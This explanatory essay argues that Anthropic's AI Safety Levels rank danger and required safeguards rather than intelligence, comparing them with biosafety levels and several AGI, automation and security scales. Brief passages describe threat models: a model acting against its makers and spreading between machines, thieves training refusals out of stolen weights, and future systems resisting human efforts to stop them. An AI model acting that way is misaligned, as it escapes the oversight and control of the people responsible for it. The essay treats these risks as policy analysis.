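# AI Safety Levels and the mistake of reading them as levels of intelligence

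## What AI Safety Levels are, and three ways of reading them as levels of intelligence

AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, are numbered tiers in a policy on catastrophic risk that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, adopted in September 2023. A model's level determines how hard the model must be to steal and what Anthropic's staff must show before they release it. Many readers mistake the levels for a scale of intelligence. They write sentences like "ASL-4 means near-AGI", where AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine as able as a person in every area.

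Specialists write this way too. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) write that ASL-4 and higher "generally refer to human level and superhuman levels of intelligence". The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are among the paper's seventeen authors.

### How the policy works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, or RSP (Anthropic, 2023), is a voluntary public commitment about the company's own conduct. A footnote defines "scaling" as "broadly increasing the capabilities and intelligence of AI systems", through more computing power in training or better algorithms. This definition may have contributed to the confusion. In the footnote, "intelligence" describes what the company is doing as it builds bigger models, and the word does not appear in the definition of any level.

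The policy covers only catastrophic risk, which Anthropic defines narrowly. A catastrophe is devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which an AI model directly causes and which would not have happened without it. This excludes bias, toxicity and misinformation, which Anthropic handles in other work, and broad social changes in which AI plays an indirect part. Because the harm must be one that would not have happened without the model, the risk depends on what the model adds to what people could already do. A model that repeats what any textbook already teaches adds little danger, even if the material itself is dangerous.

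Anthropic had two sources of catastrophe in mind. People might misuse a model, for instance to build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack, or a model might act on its own against its makers' intentions and spread from machine to machine. Merely having a model is also dangerous, even if nobody else is allowed to use it, because a thief who takes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can run it without the owner's controls. Each level therefore includes deployment measures to reduce the danger of letting people use a model, along with containment measures, mainly security, to reduce the danger of having one.

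An if-then rule connects a model to a level. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who devised the levels, described the rule at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). If a system shows certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic will not deploy it or train more powerful ones until certain safeguards are in place. He said such a rule was needed because AI improves predictably in general, but nobody can tell in advance when a model will pick up a specific skill, including a dangerous one. He compared this to a car industry in which any new model might spontaneously grow a rocket booster.

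A rule like that depends on how well the company tests its models. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic's staff had to test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) and also every three months. They designed the tests to give early warning, aiming for a safety margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute.

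For the autonomy test, for example, Anthropic listed five sample tasks as placeholders, each of which would take a competent human expert about two to eight hours. One was to add an administration page to a web application, and another was to retrain a small language model so that it insulted anyone who asked its birthday. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggered the rule.

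If a model triggered the test and the next level's containment measures already existed, staff switched them on and continued training. If the measures didn't exist, staff stopped training while they studied how dangerous the model really was. They might conclude that the test had been too cautious and write a better one. If the model really was close to the next level of risk, training stayed stopped until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed that level, staff were to lock down access to the weights immediately and call in senior executives to decide whether to delete them.

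In another footnote, Anthropic explains that it intended "ASL-N" primarily to name a set of safety measures, following the usage of laboratory biosafety levels, on which it loosely modeled the scheme. It also allowed a looser usage, in which "an ASL-3 model" is one whose capabilities require ASL-3 measures but not yet ASL-4 measures. Most public discussion uses the looser sense, which makes the number sound like a property of the model.

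### The levels in 2023

In plain words, the original table came to this:

| Level | Which models | What Anthropic undertook to do |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a language model from 2018 or a program that only plays chess | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Models with early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliable to be of practical use, or no better than a search engine | Guard the weights against opportunistic thieves, follow good practice on release, test for signs of ASL-3 |
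| ASL-3 | Models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that show low-level autonomous abilities | Make theft unlikely for criminals and terrorists and expensive for states; release only after world-class experts have tried and failed to extract seriously dangerous help |
| ASL-4 and above | Left undefined | Left undefined |

Anthropic placed its own Claude 2 at ASL-2 and thought the same was probably true of other companies' leading models.

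Meeting either condition in the ASL-3 row is enough, so a model that cannot act autonomously could still reach ASL-3 through, say, its knowledge of pathogens. "Substantially increase" is relative to what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from that baseline to prevent a race to the bottom in which each developer excuses its own model by pointing to everyone else's. The level depends on the model's underlying knowledge and abilities, regardless of which questions the released product refuses to answer, because someone who stole the weights could probably train the refusals away for less than 1% of what the model cost to train.

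Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. In the announcement that accompanied the policy, Anthropic explained that the level was "too far from present systems" to define yet, though it would probably involve "qualitative escalations" in the potential for misuse and in autonomy. Anthropic included an early guess at the contents in the policy but warned that it would likely change a lot, so ASL-4 had no settled definition in 2023. The table describes the original policy, which Anthropic has since revised several times and rewrote comprehensively in February 2026.

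### General ability and AGI

People who misread the levels take them to measure general ability, which is how well a system performs across a wide range of cognitive tasks. General ability has both breadth and depth. A chess program that beats every grandmaster has great depth but no breadth, and few people would call it generally able. Psychologists have a technical definition of general intelligence from a long tradition of testing people, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that, surprisingly, AI researchers have debated the concept largely without consulting that literature.

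AGI is AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive work. People more or less agree on that definition, but they dispute which humans to compare it with, what work to include, and how to test for a match.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, sets the threshold for AGI at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and measures it on a scale from 0 to 100%, using tests adapted from those that psychologists give to people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a definition that looks much harder to meet. It requires AI to automate the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months. In recommendations to the US government in March 2025, Anthropic described what it calls "powerful AI" as having intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines.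 Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes this description and treats it as a forecast of AGI. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion in revenue.

Some researchers would reject most of this. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to using the well-educated adult as a standard because human cognition is not itself general "in any meaningful way".

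Whether an actual system counts as AGI depends on the definition. *AGI is here*, a February 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, announced that AGI had arrived, after its author had spent about two weeks with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The post used the criteria its author would have set in 2018, which were that a system can reason about new things, make plans and achieve goals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the well-educated-adult standard, which demands parity across the whole profile of abilities, to systems that researchers had tested by 2025. Those systems fail it because, despite plenty of knowledge, they had serious gaps elsewhere, notably in storing long-term memories. The two verdicts concern different generations of models, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but a single system with such gaps could satisfy the looser criteria and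 fail the stricter ones. "Near-AGI" also depends on the definition, so a sentence that uses it can't be judged true or false until the writer says whose definition of AGI is meant.

### Three claims

People who read safety levels as levels of intelligence can mean at least three things, which differ a lot in how much they assert.

The **strong claim** is that the safety level is itself a rank of general ability. Someone who holds it might write, "ASL-3 is the next grade of intelligence up from ASL-2." The phrase from Dalrymple and colleagues about human and superhuman levels makes this claim, at least on its face. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) comes close to it by presenting ASL-1 as the level for "narrow AI models" and ASL-2 as the level for current general-purpose ones, though it also refers to catastrophe. If the strong claim were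 true, two models of equal general ability would always share a level, and a more able model would never have a lower level than a less able one. Only a change in a model's general ability could change its level.

The **middle claim** is that reaching a particular level, most often ASL-4, implies that a model is at or near AGI. People who say "ASL-4 means near-AGI" are usually making this claim. They can accept that Anthropic defines the levels by danger and still hold it, because they think a model that dangerous would need something close to a human range of abilities. The *FLI Governance Framework Figure* (2023) is a table in which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, borrowed the ASL labels for its own regulatory proposal. Its entry for ASL-4 is "AGI potential".

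The middle claim is true only if every ability that could put a model into ASL-4 is out of reach for a system without that breadth. If a narrower system could have even one of these abilities, the claim is false. The claim is easily confused with its converse, that any AGI would need at least ASL-4 safeguards. The converse may well be true, but it doesn't support the middle claim, because many systems that are nowhere near AGI might need those safeguards too.

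The strong claim does not imply the middle one, because a ranking of models by ability would not settle where on the ranking AGI falls. The **weak claim**, which follows from the strong one, is that a higher level is some evidence of greater general ability. For example, someone might say, "Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under ASL-3 protections, so it is probably more capable overall than the models before it."

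That asks for much less. Take two models, A and B, at different levels. The weak claim needs only that

P(A is more able than B, given that A's level is higher) > 1/2.

This reading would hold if dangerous skills and general skills tend to grow together as developers scale up their models, even if nobody designed the levels to track general skills. A minority of exceptions would not refute it.

How useful such evidence would be depends on what the reader already knows and on what Anthropic knew when it chose the safeguards. Later models tend to be more able than earlier ones, so a reader who knows the release dates might learn little or nothing more from the levels. In *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, Anthropic explained that it had not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 required the ASL-3 Standard. It applied the protections anyway, because its policy calls for them whenever it cannot yet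 determine that a model is far enough below the threshold.

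## What a biosafety level measures

Anthropic took its numbering from the biosafety levels (BSLs) that US laboratories use for work with bacteria, viruses and other biological agents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) describe the levels in a joint manual, first issued in 1984. The current edition, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, dates from 2020. It is advisory, although its editors recognise that some people treat it as regulation.

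### The four levels

Each BSL is a combination of working practices, safety equipment and building features. The levels are ordered by how much protection they provide, and each adds to the one below, so a BSL-3 laboratory must also do everything that BSL-1 and BSL-2 require. The table mostly condenses ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), a biosafety association's guide to the manual. The example agents come from Labster's *Summary of biosafety level*, a teaching page. A biosafety cabinet is an enclosed, ventilated workspace with filtered exhaust, an aerosol is a mist fine enough to inhale, and an autoclave sterilises with hot steam.

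| Level | Agents, with an example | Practices | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood agents that do not normally make healthy adults ill, such as *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium | Wash hands, keep food out, handle sharps safely, decontaminate benches and waste | Gloves; an open bench is enough | An ordinary, well-lit room with a sink |
| BSL-2 | Agents that cause human disease and pose a moderate danger, such as hepatitis B virus | Limit access, run an occupational health programme | A biosafety cabinet for any work that may splash or create aerosols | Self-closing, lockable doors; an autoclave in the facility |
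| BSL-3 | Agents that can cause serious or lethal disease when people inhale them, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | Control access, carry live material out only in double containers | A cabinet for all work with infectious material; solid-front gowns; respirators as needed | Two sets of self-closing doors, a hands-free sink, ducted air that flows into the laboratory |
| BSL-4 | Exotic agents that often kill and typically have no vaccine or treatment, such as Ebola virus | Change clothes on the way in, shower on the way out, inspect life-support systems daily | Full-body suits with their own air supply | Airlocks, a sealed inner shell, separate ventilation |

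Much of the difference between BSL-2 and BSL-3 concerns airborne infection. In a laboratory, people mostly catch hepatitis B through needle pricks, cuts and splashes, so careful handling of sharps prevents many infections. People catch tuberculosis by breathing, so the building itself has to keep air from escaping. A BSL-1 laboratory, by contrast, may even be open to general building traffic, according to Oregon State University's *BSL-1 vs BSL-2 Requirements (BMBL 6th Edition)* (2026).

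Some agents belong at BSL-4 because nobody understands them well enough yet. A North Dakota State University chart, based on the manual's previous edition, places agents at BSL-4 when they are immunologically almost identical to one that requires that level. They stay there "until data are available to redesignate the level". Anthropic followed similar logic when it applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4.

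### Risk groups

Scientists also sort the agents themselves into four numbered risk groups. According to ABSA International, countries may consider how readily an agent causes disease, how it spreads, which hosts it infects, and whether effective vaccines and treatments exist. The University of Montana's *Chapter 7*, for example, places *E. coli* in Risk Group 1, Epstein-Barr virus (which causes glandular fever) in Risk Group 2, and the tuberculosis bacterium in Risk Group 3.

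Organisms are classified by risk group, and the work done with them is assigned a biosafety level (BSL). The two numbers are often the same, but the University of Illinois cautions that risk groups "correlate with but do not equate to" biosafety levels. Stony Brook University's *Biosafety Risk Assessment / Risk Groups* says that laboratories can safely handle some Risk Group 3 agents at BSL-2 under certain conditions. The level can also be higher than the risk group. For example, according to Alfaisal University, an experiment that produces high-concentration aerosols of a Risk Group 2 organism may require BSL-3.

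Florida State University's table of agents puts rabies virus, poliovirus and HIV at BSL-2, and raises each by one level if the work could create aerosols, involves infected animals or tissue, or uses large quantities of virus. Containment for the virus that causes COVID-19 varies even more. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2021) pointed out that people carry out rapid tests for it outside laboratories, while scientists who isolate the live virus use much stronger containment.

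This flexibility does not extend to the highest risk group. NIH requires BSL-4 for all work with Risk Group 4 agents, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager.

### How a risk assessment sets the level

CDC names "protocol-driven risk assessment" as the core principle of the US manual. This means the people responsible for safety start from the planned laboratory work, and the organism is only part of that.

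WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) defines risk as a combination of the likelihood of an accident and the harm that would follow. In its example, a vial of blood containing Ebola virus poses no risk to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood.

Staff first gather information about the agent, the procedure, the building and the workers. They then estimate likelihood and consequence separately, because the two depend on different facts. If a tiny amount of an agent can infect someone, an accident will be worse but no more likely, whereas centrifuges and poorly trained workers make accidents more likely. Geography matters too, because an infection that escapes into a community where the disease is unfamiliar has more susceptible people to spread to. WHO's simplified matrix rates a severe outcome as a medium risk if it is unlikely and a very high risk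 if it is likely.

Next, staff compare the result with the risk they are prepared to accept. If the risk is too high, they can switch to a safer procedure, use a weakened strain, add equipment or abandon the work. They then check how much risk remains, and they repeat the process when the people, equipment or procedure changes.

Suppose a laboratory that has been testing small samples for rabies decides to grow the virus in bulk. The virus is as deadly as before (rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms appear), but there is far more of it to spill or inhale. Because accidental infection is now more likely, the work moves from BSL-2 to BSL-3 under Florida State's table.

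### Why the World Health Organization dropped the numbers

WHO used risk groups and biosafety levels in earlier editions of its laboratory biosafety manual. It dropped both in 2020, as Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published* (2021) explains.

In the foreword, WHO concedes that the old classifications may have been a logical starting point but says they led to the "misconception" that an agent's risk group corresponds directly to the biosafety level of a laboratory. The actual risk also depends on the procedure and on the competence of the staff, which a number looked up from the organism's name does not reflect. WHO cites a review of recent laboratory infections, which found that human factors caused most of them and failures of engineering controls caused fewer. It suggests that even the best-engineered laboratory is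 "only as good as its least competent worker".

Cost was another reason. A laboratory that builds whatever containment matches an agent's number may pay for features its procedures do not need, and WHO was writing partly for countries with unreliable electricity and few trained staff. Laboratory methods had also changed since the previous edition in 2004. Many laboratories now diagnose infections with PCR, which detects genetic material, and no longer need to do the far riskier work of growing the live agent. Lab Manager, however, warns that people who look up the agent and read off the level tend to end up with too little protection.

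WHO replaced the numbers with core requirements for every laboratory, heightened control measures for work that remains too risky under those requirements, and maximum containment measures for the most dangerous work. ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* matches BSL-2 and BSL-3 to the heightened measures and BSL-4 to maximum containment. WHO still grades precautions from light to heavy, but without numbers that people can match to risk group numbers. CDC and NIH kept their four numbers but also rely on risk assessment, so they disagree with WHO more about labels than about how to keep people safe.

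### What the number ranks

A BSL-3 designation describes a laboratory's precautions, such as its doors, airflow and gowns, and implies that somebody judged the work dangerous enough to need them. It doesn't identify the organism, which could be tuberculosis bacteria in a routine experiment or rabies virus in bulk.

Laboratories sometimes use an unofficial label, BSL-2+, which typically means BSL-3 practices in a BSL-2 facility, according to Lab Manager. The label makes sense if the numbers refer to precautions rather than organisms, since a laboratory can adopt only some of the next level's precautions.

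Even the level at which people usually handle an organism doesn't indicate how complex the organism is. *Bacillus subtilis*, at BSL-1, is a free-living bacterium with roughly 4,000 genes, while Ebola virus, at BSL-4, has seven and can't reproduce without a host cell. The table's two viruses (BSL-2 and BSL-4) are both less complex than its two bacteria (BSL-1 and BSL-3).

Risk groups rank organisms by the danger they pose to people, which depends partly on what people can do about it. If researchers found a reliable cure for a disease, they might have grounds to move the pathogen to a lower risk group, even though the pathogen itself had not changed. Anthropic similarly wrote in 2023 that a model that needed ASL-3 measures might later need only ASL-2 measures if defences against biological or cyber threats improved or if dangerous information became more widely available.

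Laboratory workers make a mistake much like the misreading of ASLs. Lab Manager calls the sentence "We work with a Level 3 organism" a category error, because it gives a microbe a number that describes a room or a procedure. The phrase "an ASL-3 model" has the same grammar, and Anthropic allowed it as shorthand even though its policy compares the levels themselves to BSLs.

The shorthand is more defensible for AI than for microbiology. A virologist can often work at a lower biosafety level by choosing a less hazardous procedure, but the ASL in the 2023 policy depends on a model's underlying abilities, regardless of its use. In this respect an ASL resembles a risk group as much as a biosafety level. Biologists number the two separately and still confuse them, while Anthropic used one number for both the danger of the model and the precautions. Treating the ASL as a kind of risk group still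 only ranks models by danger. Ranking them by intelligence would require a further argument, just as a biologist would need one to infer Ebola's complexity from its deadliness.

### Two differences between the scales

Anthropic acknowledged two differences when it borrowed the scheme. The higher ASLs described systems that nobody had built, whereas the highest BSLs cover specific pathogens that exist today. The ASLs would also probably continue past ASL-4, but the BSLs stop at four.

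Anthropic compared the first problem to "building the airplane while flying it", because it had to start acting on parts of the policy before it could specify the rest. Biosafety staff also face unknowns, such as when a new disease breaks out, and WHO advises them to treat every specimen as potentially infectious. But they can still ask where the specimen came from, how ill the patient was and how the disease seems to spread. Nobody could ask the equivalent questions about an ASL-4 model in 2023. Anthropic declined to define the levels beyond ASL-4, noting only that they might include systems that could survive in the long term against concerted human resistance, or that could entirely automate scientific research.

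Together, these differences mean that AI developers are expected to move up the ASLs over time, while laboratories are not expected to move up the BSLs. Laboratories use all four BSLs today, and a university could run BSL-2 laboratories for fifty years without falling behind. There is no BSL-5, and a newly discovered microbe might call for precautions at any of the four existing levels.

The ASLs were numbered in the order that models were expected to reach them. Anthropic's 2023 table ran from the models of 2018, through the company's current level, to the level it was preparing for. Models would move up through scaling, so someone who watched the level rise would expect to see newer, larger and more capable models at the same time. They could easily come to treat the level as a measure of how capable the models are.

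The undefined levels probably made that step easier. Readers can look up Ebola to see what BSL-4 is for, but in 2023 all they could find about the purpose of ASL-4 was Anthropic's early guess, and AGI was the most famous thing that people expected to come next in AI. The Future of Life Institute's table, which has "AGI potential" in the row for ASL-4, dates from that year. The lack of a top level also matters, because numbers that keep rising as a technology develops look a lot like version numbers, and people are used to version 4 of a product being better than version 3.

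An open-ended scale doesn't have to measure progress. Earthquake magnitudes, like ASLs, have no fixed maximum, but people don't think of a magnitude 7 earthquake as a more advanced version of a magnitude 6, because earthquakes don't happen in order of size. Anthropic expected to reach the ASLs in order because it expected models to become more dangerous as it scaled them up.

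## Numbered scales that do grade general ability

Ranking AI systems by general ability requires comparing them across a wide range of tasks, including harmless ones. Anthropic doesn't need to do that to choose a safety level. Other organisations have built scales that track general ability, and they number the levels much as Anthropic numbers the ASLs.

### DeepMind's Levels of AGI

In November 2023, two months after Anthropic published its policy, eight researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a numbered scale of general ability. They thought that a hundred experts asked to define AGI would probably give a hundred related but different answers, and that defining levels would be more useful than arguing about a single threshold. They based the scale on the car industry's levels of driving automation.

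*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. The table gives some of the paper's examples.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
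| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly (spelling and grammar), DALL-E 2 (images) | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (the board game Go) | None |
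| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish (chess), AlphaFold (the shapes of proteins) | None |

Each rating in the right-hand column is a minimum. A system counts as Competent AGI if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and it may be far better at some of them. "Skilled" adults are those who have the relevant skill, so testers would compare a system's English prose only with that of people literate and fluent in English. The tasks don't have to include physical ones, but they must include learning new skills.

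A system that does most cognitive work no better than an unskilled person is only at Level 1 as a general system, even if it matches the top 1% of specialists in chemistry and law. Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but still Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated them Emerging AGI (Level 1) overall. Those ratings are three years old and apply to much weaker models than today's.

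The researchers call their placements approximations, because they did not propose a test. They left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must master. They guessed that the share would be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent despite gaps in their own abilities. It would be easier to show that a system had not reached a level, because testers would only need to find several tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

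Even on this scale, 4 doesn't mean "near-AGI", because a general system at Level 4 would already count as AGI by many people's definitions. Morris and colleagues think Level 2, Competent AGI, best matches many existing definitions. They match Level 1 to the view of two other AI researchers that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI, and Level 4 to OpenAI's definition, which requires AI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

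Anthropic and DeepMind can grade the same chess program very differently. A program that only plays chess is at ASL-1, but Morris and colleagues at DeepMind put Deep Blue at Level 4 and Stockfish at Level 5. They rated how well the programs play, while Anthropic considers whether a program could help cause a catastrophe. Since the DeepMind ratings here are for a narrow skill, the example shows only that danger is distinct from performance, not from general ability.

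### How DeepMind's researchers treat autonomy and risk

Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, which also runs from 0 to 5. It describes how people and an AI system divide up a task:

- At 0, people do everything.
- At 1, the AI is a tool, such as a search engine, and a person stays in full control.
- At 2, it is a consultant that does substantial work when a person calls on it.
- At 3, it is a collaborator on an equal footing, such as a chess program that trains a player.
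- At 4, it is an expert that drives the work while a person guides it or does parts of it.
- At 5, it is an agent that acts on its own.

More capable systems make the higher autonomy levels possible, but people still choose which level to use. A driving instructor might want a learner to drive manually even if the car could drive itself anywhere. Similarly, a company that owned a Virtuoso AGI could use it only as a consultant.

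"Levels of AGI" doesn't equate risk with performance. It predicts that new risks will appear as systems move up the scale, with extreme ones most likely at Virtuoso AGI and above, which gives some support to the idea that danger and general ability grow together. But it also predicts that some risks will shrink. An Expert AGI would probably displace more workers than a Competent one but make fewer mistakes. The order in which a system acquires skills could matter too, since it might be dangerous for one to learn a lot of chemical engineering before it became good at ethical reasoning. Two systems at the same general level could therefore carry quite different risks.

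In a short discussion of Anthropic's policy, Morris and colleagues describe the ASLs as defining "the level of risk associated with an AI system" and note that the leading generative models of the time, the same kinds of models they had placed at Level 1 of the DeepMind scale, were at ASL-2. They suggest that a future AGI test should include items matched to the dangerous abilities in Anthropic's policy, so that people could connect points on the DeepMind scale to specific risks and precautions. They probably would not have suggested this if they thought the ASLs were already a scale of general ability.

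### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, showed its employees a five-level scale on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI planned to share the scale with investors and other outsiders as well. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
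2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can help with invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an entire organisation.

Quartz describes a Reasoner as a system that can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate but no access to tools, and an Agent as one that can act on a user's behalf for several days. In July 2024, OpenAI's executives believed the company was at level 1 and close to level 2.

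Business Insider's *OpenAI is reportedly nearing AI systems that can reason* (2024) says OpenAI's scale ranks systems "by levels of intelligence". That description is fair, though it would fit Anthropic's scale poorly. OpenAI devised its levels to track progress toward AGI, and none of the reported definitions mentions danger or precautions.

OpenAI's scale is looser than DeepMind's, however. Morris and colleagues rate every system by how many skilled people it can match on most tasks. OpenAI's definitions switch from conversation to problem-solving to taking action, and these abilities need not arrive in that order. Simple trading programs, for example, took actions for days at a time long before any chatbot could hold a decent conversation. The scale works as a ranking only if each level includes the abilities of the levels below it, which OpenAI presumably intended.

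It is also unclear where AGI falls on OpenAI's five-level scale. Axios calls the steps levels "of" AGI, while PYMNTS describes them as a way to track progress toward it. Goldman (2024) asks where AGI is in the headline of *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, since OpenAI's founding mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. Under OpenAI's definition, AGI is probably at level 5 or just below it. A system that could run a whole organisation would have to do many kinds of valuable work, whereas one that could run errands for several days might not outperform anyone.

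If that is right, "level 4 means near-AGI" is a reasonable description of OpenAI's scale. Someone who learned that scale first could easily read "ASL-4" the same way.

### Anthropic's automation levels

Anthropic made confusion more likely in September 2026, when it published figures on a scale of automation levels (ALs). An AL grades a piece of work by how much of it AI does and how closely people supervise the AI.

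The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Many experts want to know when AI will fully automate AI research, because they think this would greatly speed up further progress. They have mostly had to rely on indirect signs, such as computing power or test scores. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes looking at the work directly. (O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, but its descriptions are too vague to be much use here.) Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks that AI companies carry out, such as watching a training run for problems, and rated how far current AI automates each one.

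| Level | How people and AI share the task |
|---|---|
| AL0: Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1: Marginal | AI is occasionally handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text |
| AL2: Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person does most of the driving and reviews everything |
| AL3: Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
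| AL4: Leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5: Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applies the scale to the company's own research. Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* adds that more than 90% was at AL3 or above and that none had reached AL5. That leaves at least 64% at AL3, so Claude was still working under close human direction most of the time.

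On Epoch AI's definition of AL4, a person still makes the request and approves the result. "Leads" is an unfortunate word for this level because it suggests that Claude directs a team or sets the research agenda. Campbell (2026) sensibly puts it in quotation marks in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. AL5, the top level, is closer to what most people would imagine. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that an AL5 system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy a solution without any human involvement.

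Anthropic based the measurement on internal records, including messages on Slack, its workplace chat system. It used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude was in effect rating Claude's contribution. The figures could still be right, but the choice between AL3 and AL4 can depend on how closely a person directed the work, and a written record may not be enough to determine that. Epoch AI's researchers call their own ratings "quite subjective".

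METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR had extensive access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also warns that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Claude might lead one task and only assist with another on the same afternoon, which is why Anthropic reports a percentage. Even perfectly accurate figures would therefore not give Claude a level, and calling it "an AL4 model" would be a mistake much like the laboratory worker's "Level 3 organism".

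The percentage can also change for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Staff might get better tools or start to trust the model with tasks it could have done months earlier. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if AI companies coordinate to slow development. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is still some evidence that Claude improved at AI research, but general ability covers many other kinds of work.

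### What the digit 4 means on six scales

Readers of AI policy are also likely to meet the five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND. The levels are for protecting a model from theft, and the report defines each by the attackers it should stop. Security level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs. SL4 should stop most routine operations by the world's leading hacking organisations, which mostly belong to states, and SL5 should stop even their top-priority operations.

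Scales that use the same numbers are easy to confuse, especially when their abbreviations are as similar as AL4, SL4 and ASL-4. Morris and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a fully self-driving car, which is at Level 5 on the car industry's scale, might arguably count as only Level 4 on theirs. Still, OpenAI's levels can't explain every misreading of Anthropic's, since the Future of Life Institute's table dates from the year before OpenAI showed its staff the five levels.

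| Label | What people grade | What 4 means | What moving up means |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-4 | A laboratory's precautions | Full-body suits, airlocks and a sealed building for agents such as Ebola virus | Stronger containment |
| ASL-4 | The safety measures for a model or, loosely, the model that needs them | Stronger measures than at ASL-3, which Anthropic had not yet defined in 2023 | More danger to guard against, and stronger safeguards |
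| AL4 | A piece of AI research work | AI does most of it from a high-level request, and a person supervises | People do less of the work |
| OpenAI's level 4 | AI systems, by the kind of work they can do | AI that can help with invention | Progress toward AI that can do the work of an organisation |
| DeepMind's Level 4 | An AI system's performance, on a narrow or a wide range of tasks | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Outperforming more people |
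| RAND's SL4 | The security around a model's weights | Likely to stop most routine operations by leading state hackers | Stopping more capable attackers |

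## How developers' written policies use the numbers, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and the meaning of the ASL number changed slightly over that time. In the first version, the number could apply to a set of safeguards, a model or a laboratory. From October 2024, it officially applied only to safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic stopped using it to plan for future models.

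### Version 1.0: one number for safeguards and models

Anthropic defined ASL-2 in the main text "as models that do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe", but in the footnote to that sentence, on biosafety levels, it reserved "ASL-N" primarily for safety measures. Readers who skip the footnote miss that the term is mainly for safeguards. Anthropic defined ASL-3 in the same order, starting with what "an ASL-3 model" can do and then listing the safeguards.

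The summary table is also inconsistent. Anthropic wrote "our current safety level" beside ASL-2. Beside ASL-3 it wrote "currently preparing these measures", which makes sense only if ASL-3 is a set of measures. In its early sketch of ASL-4, it referred to "operating an ASL-4 lab", using the term as a biologist would use "BSL-4".

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, gives a tidier account of the 2023 policy. In this account, Anthropic defined capability levels separately from the required safeguards and called the safeguards "AI Safety Levels". That matches the footnote, but Anthropic took another year to write the rest of the policy that way.

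None of these uses makes the number a rank of general ability. But once the number could describe a model, readers had to work out which property of the model it described, and several passages in the 2023 text suggested it was ability.

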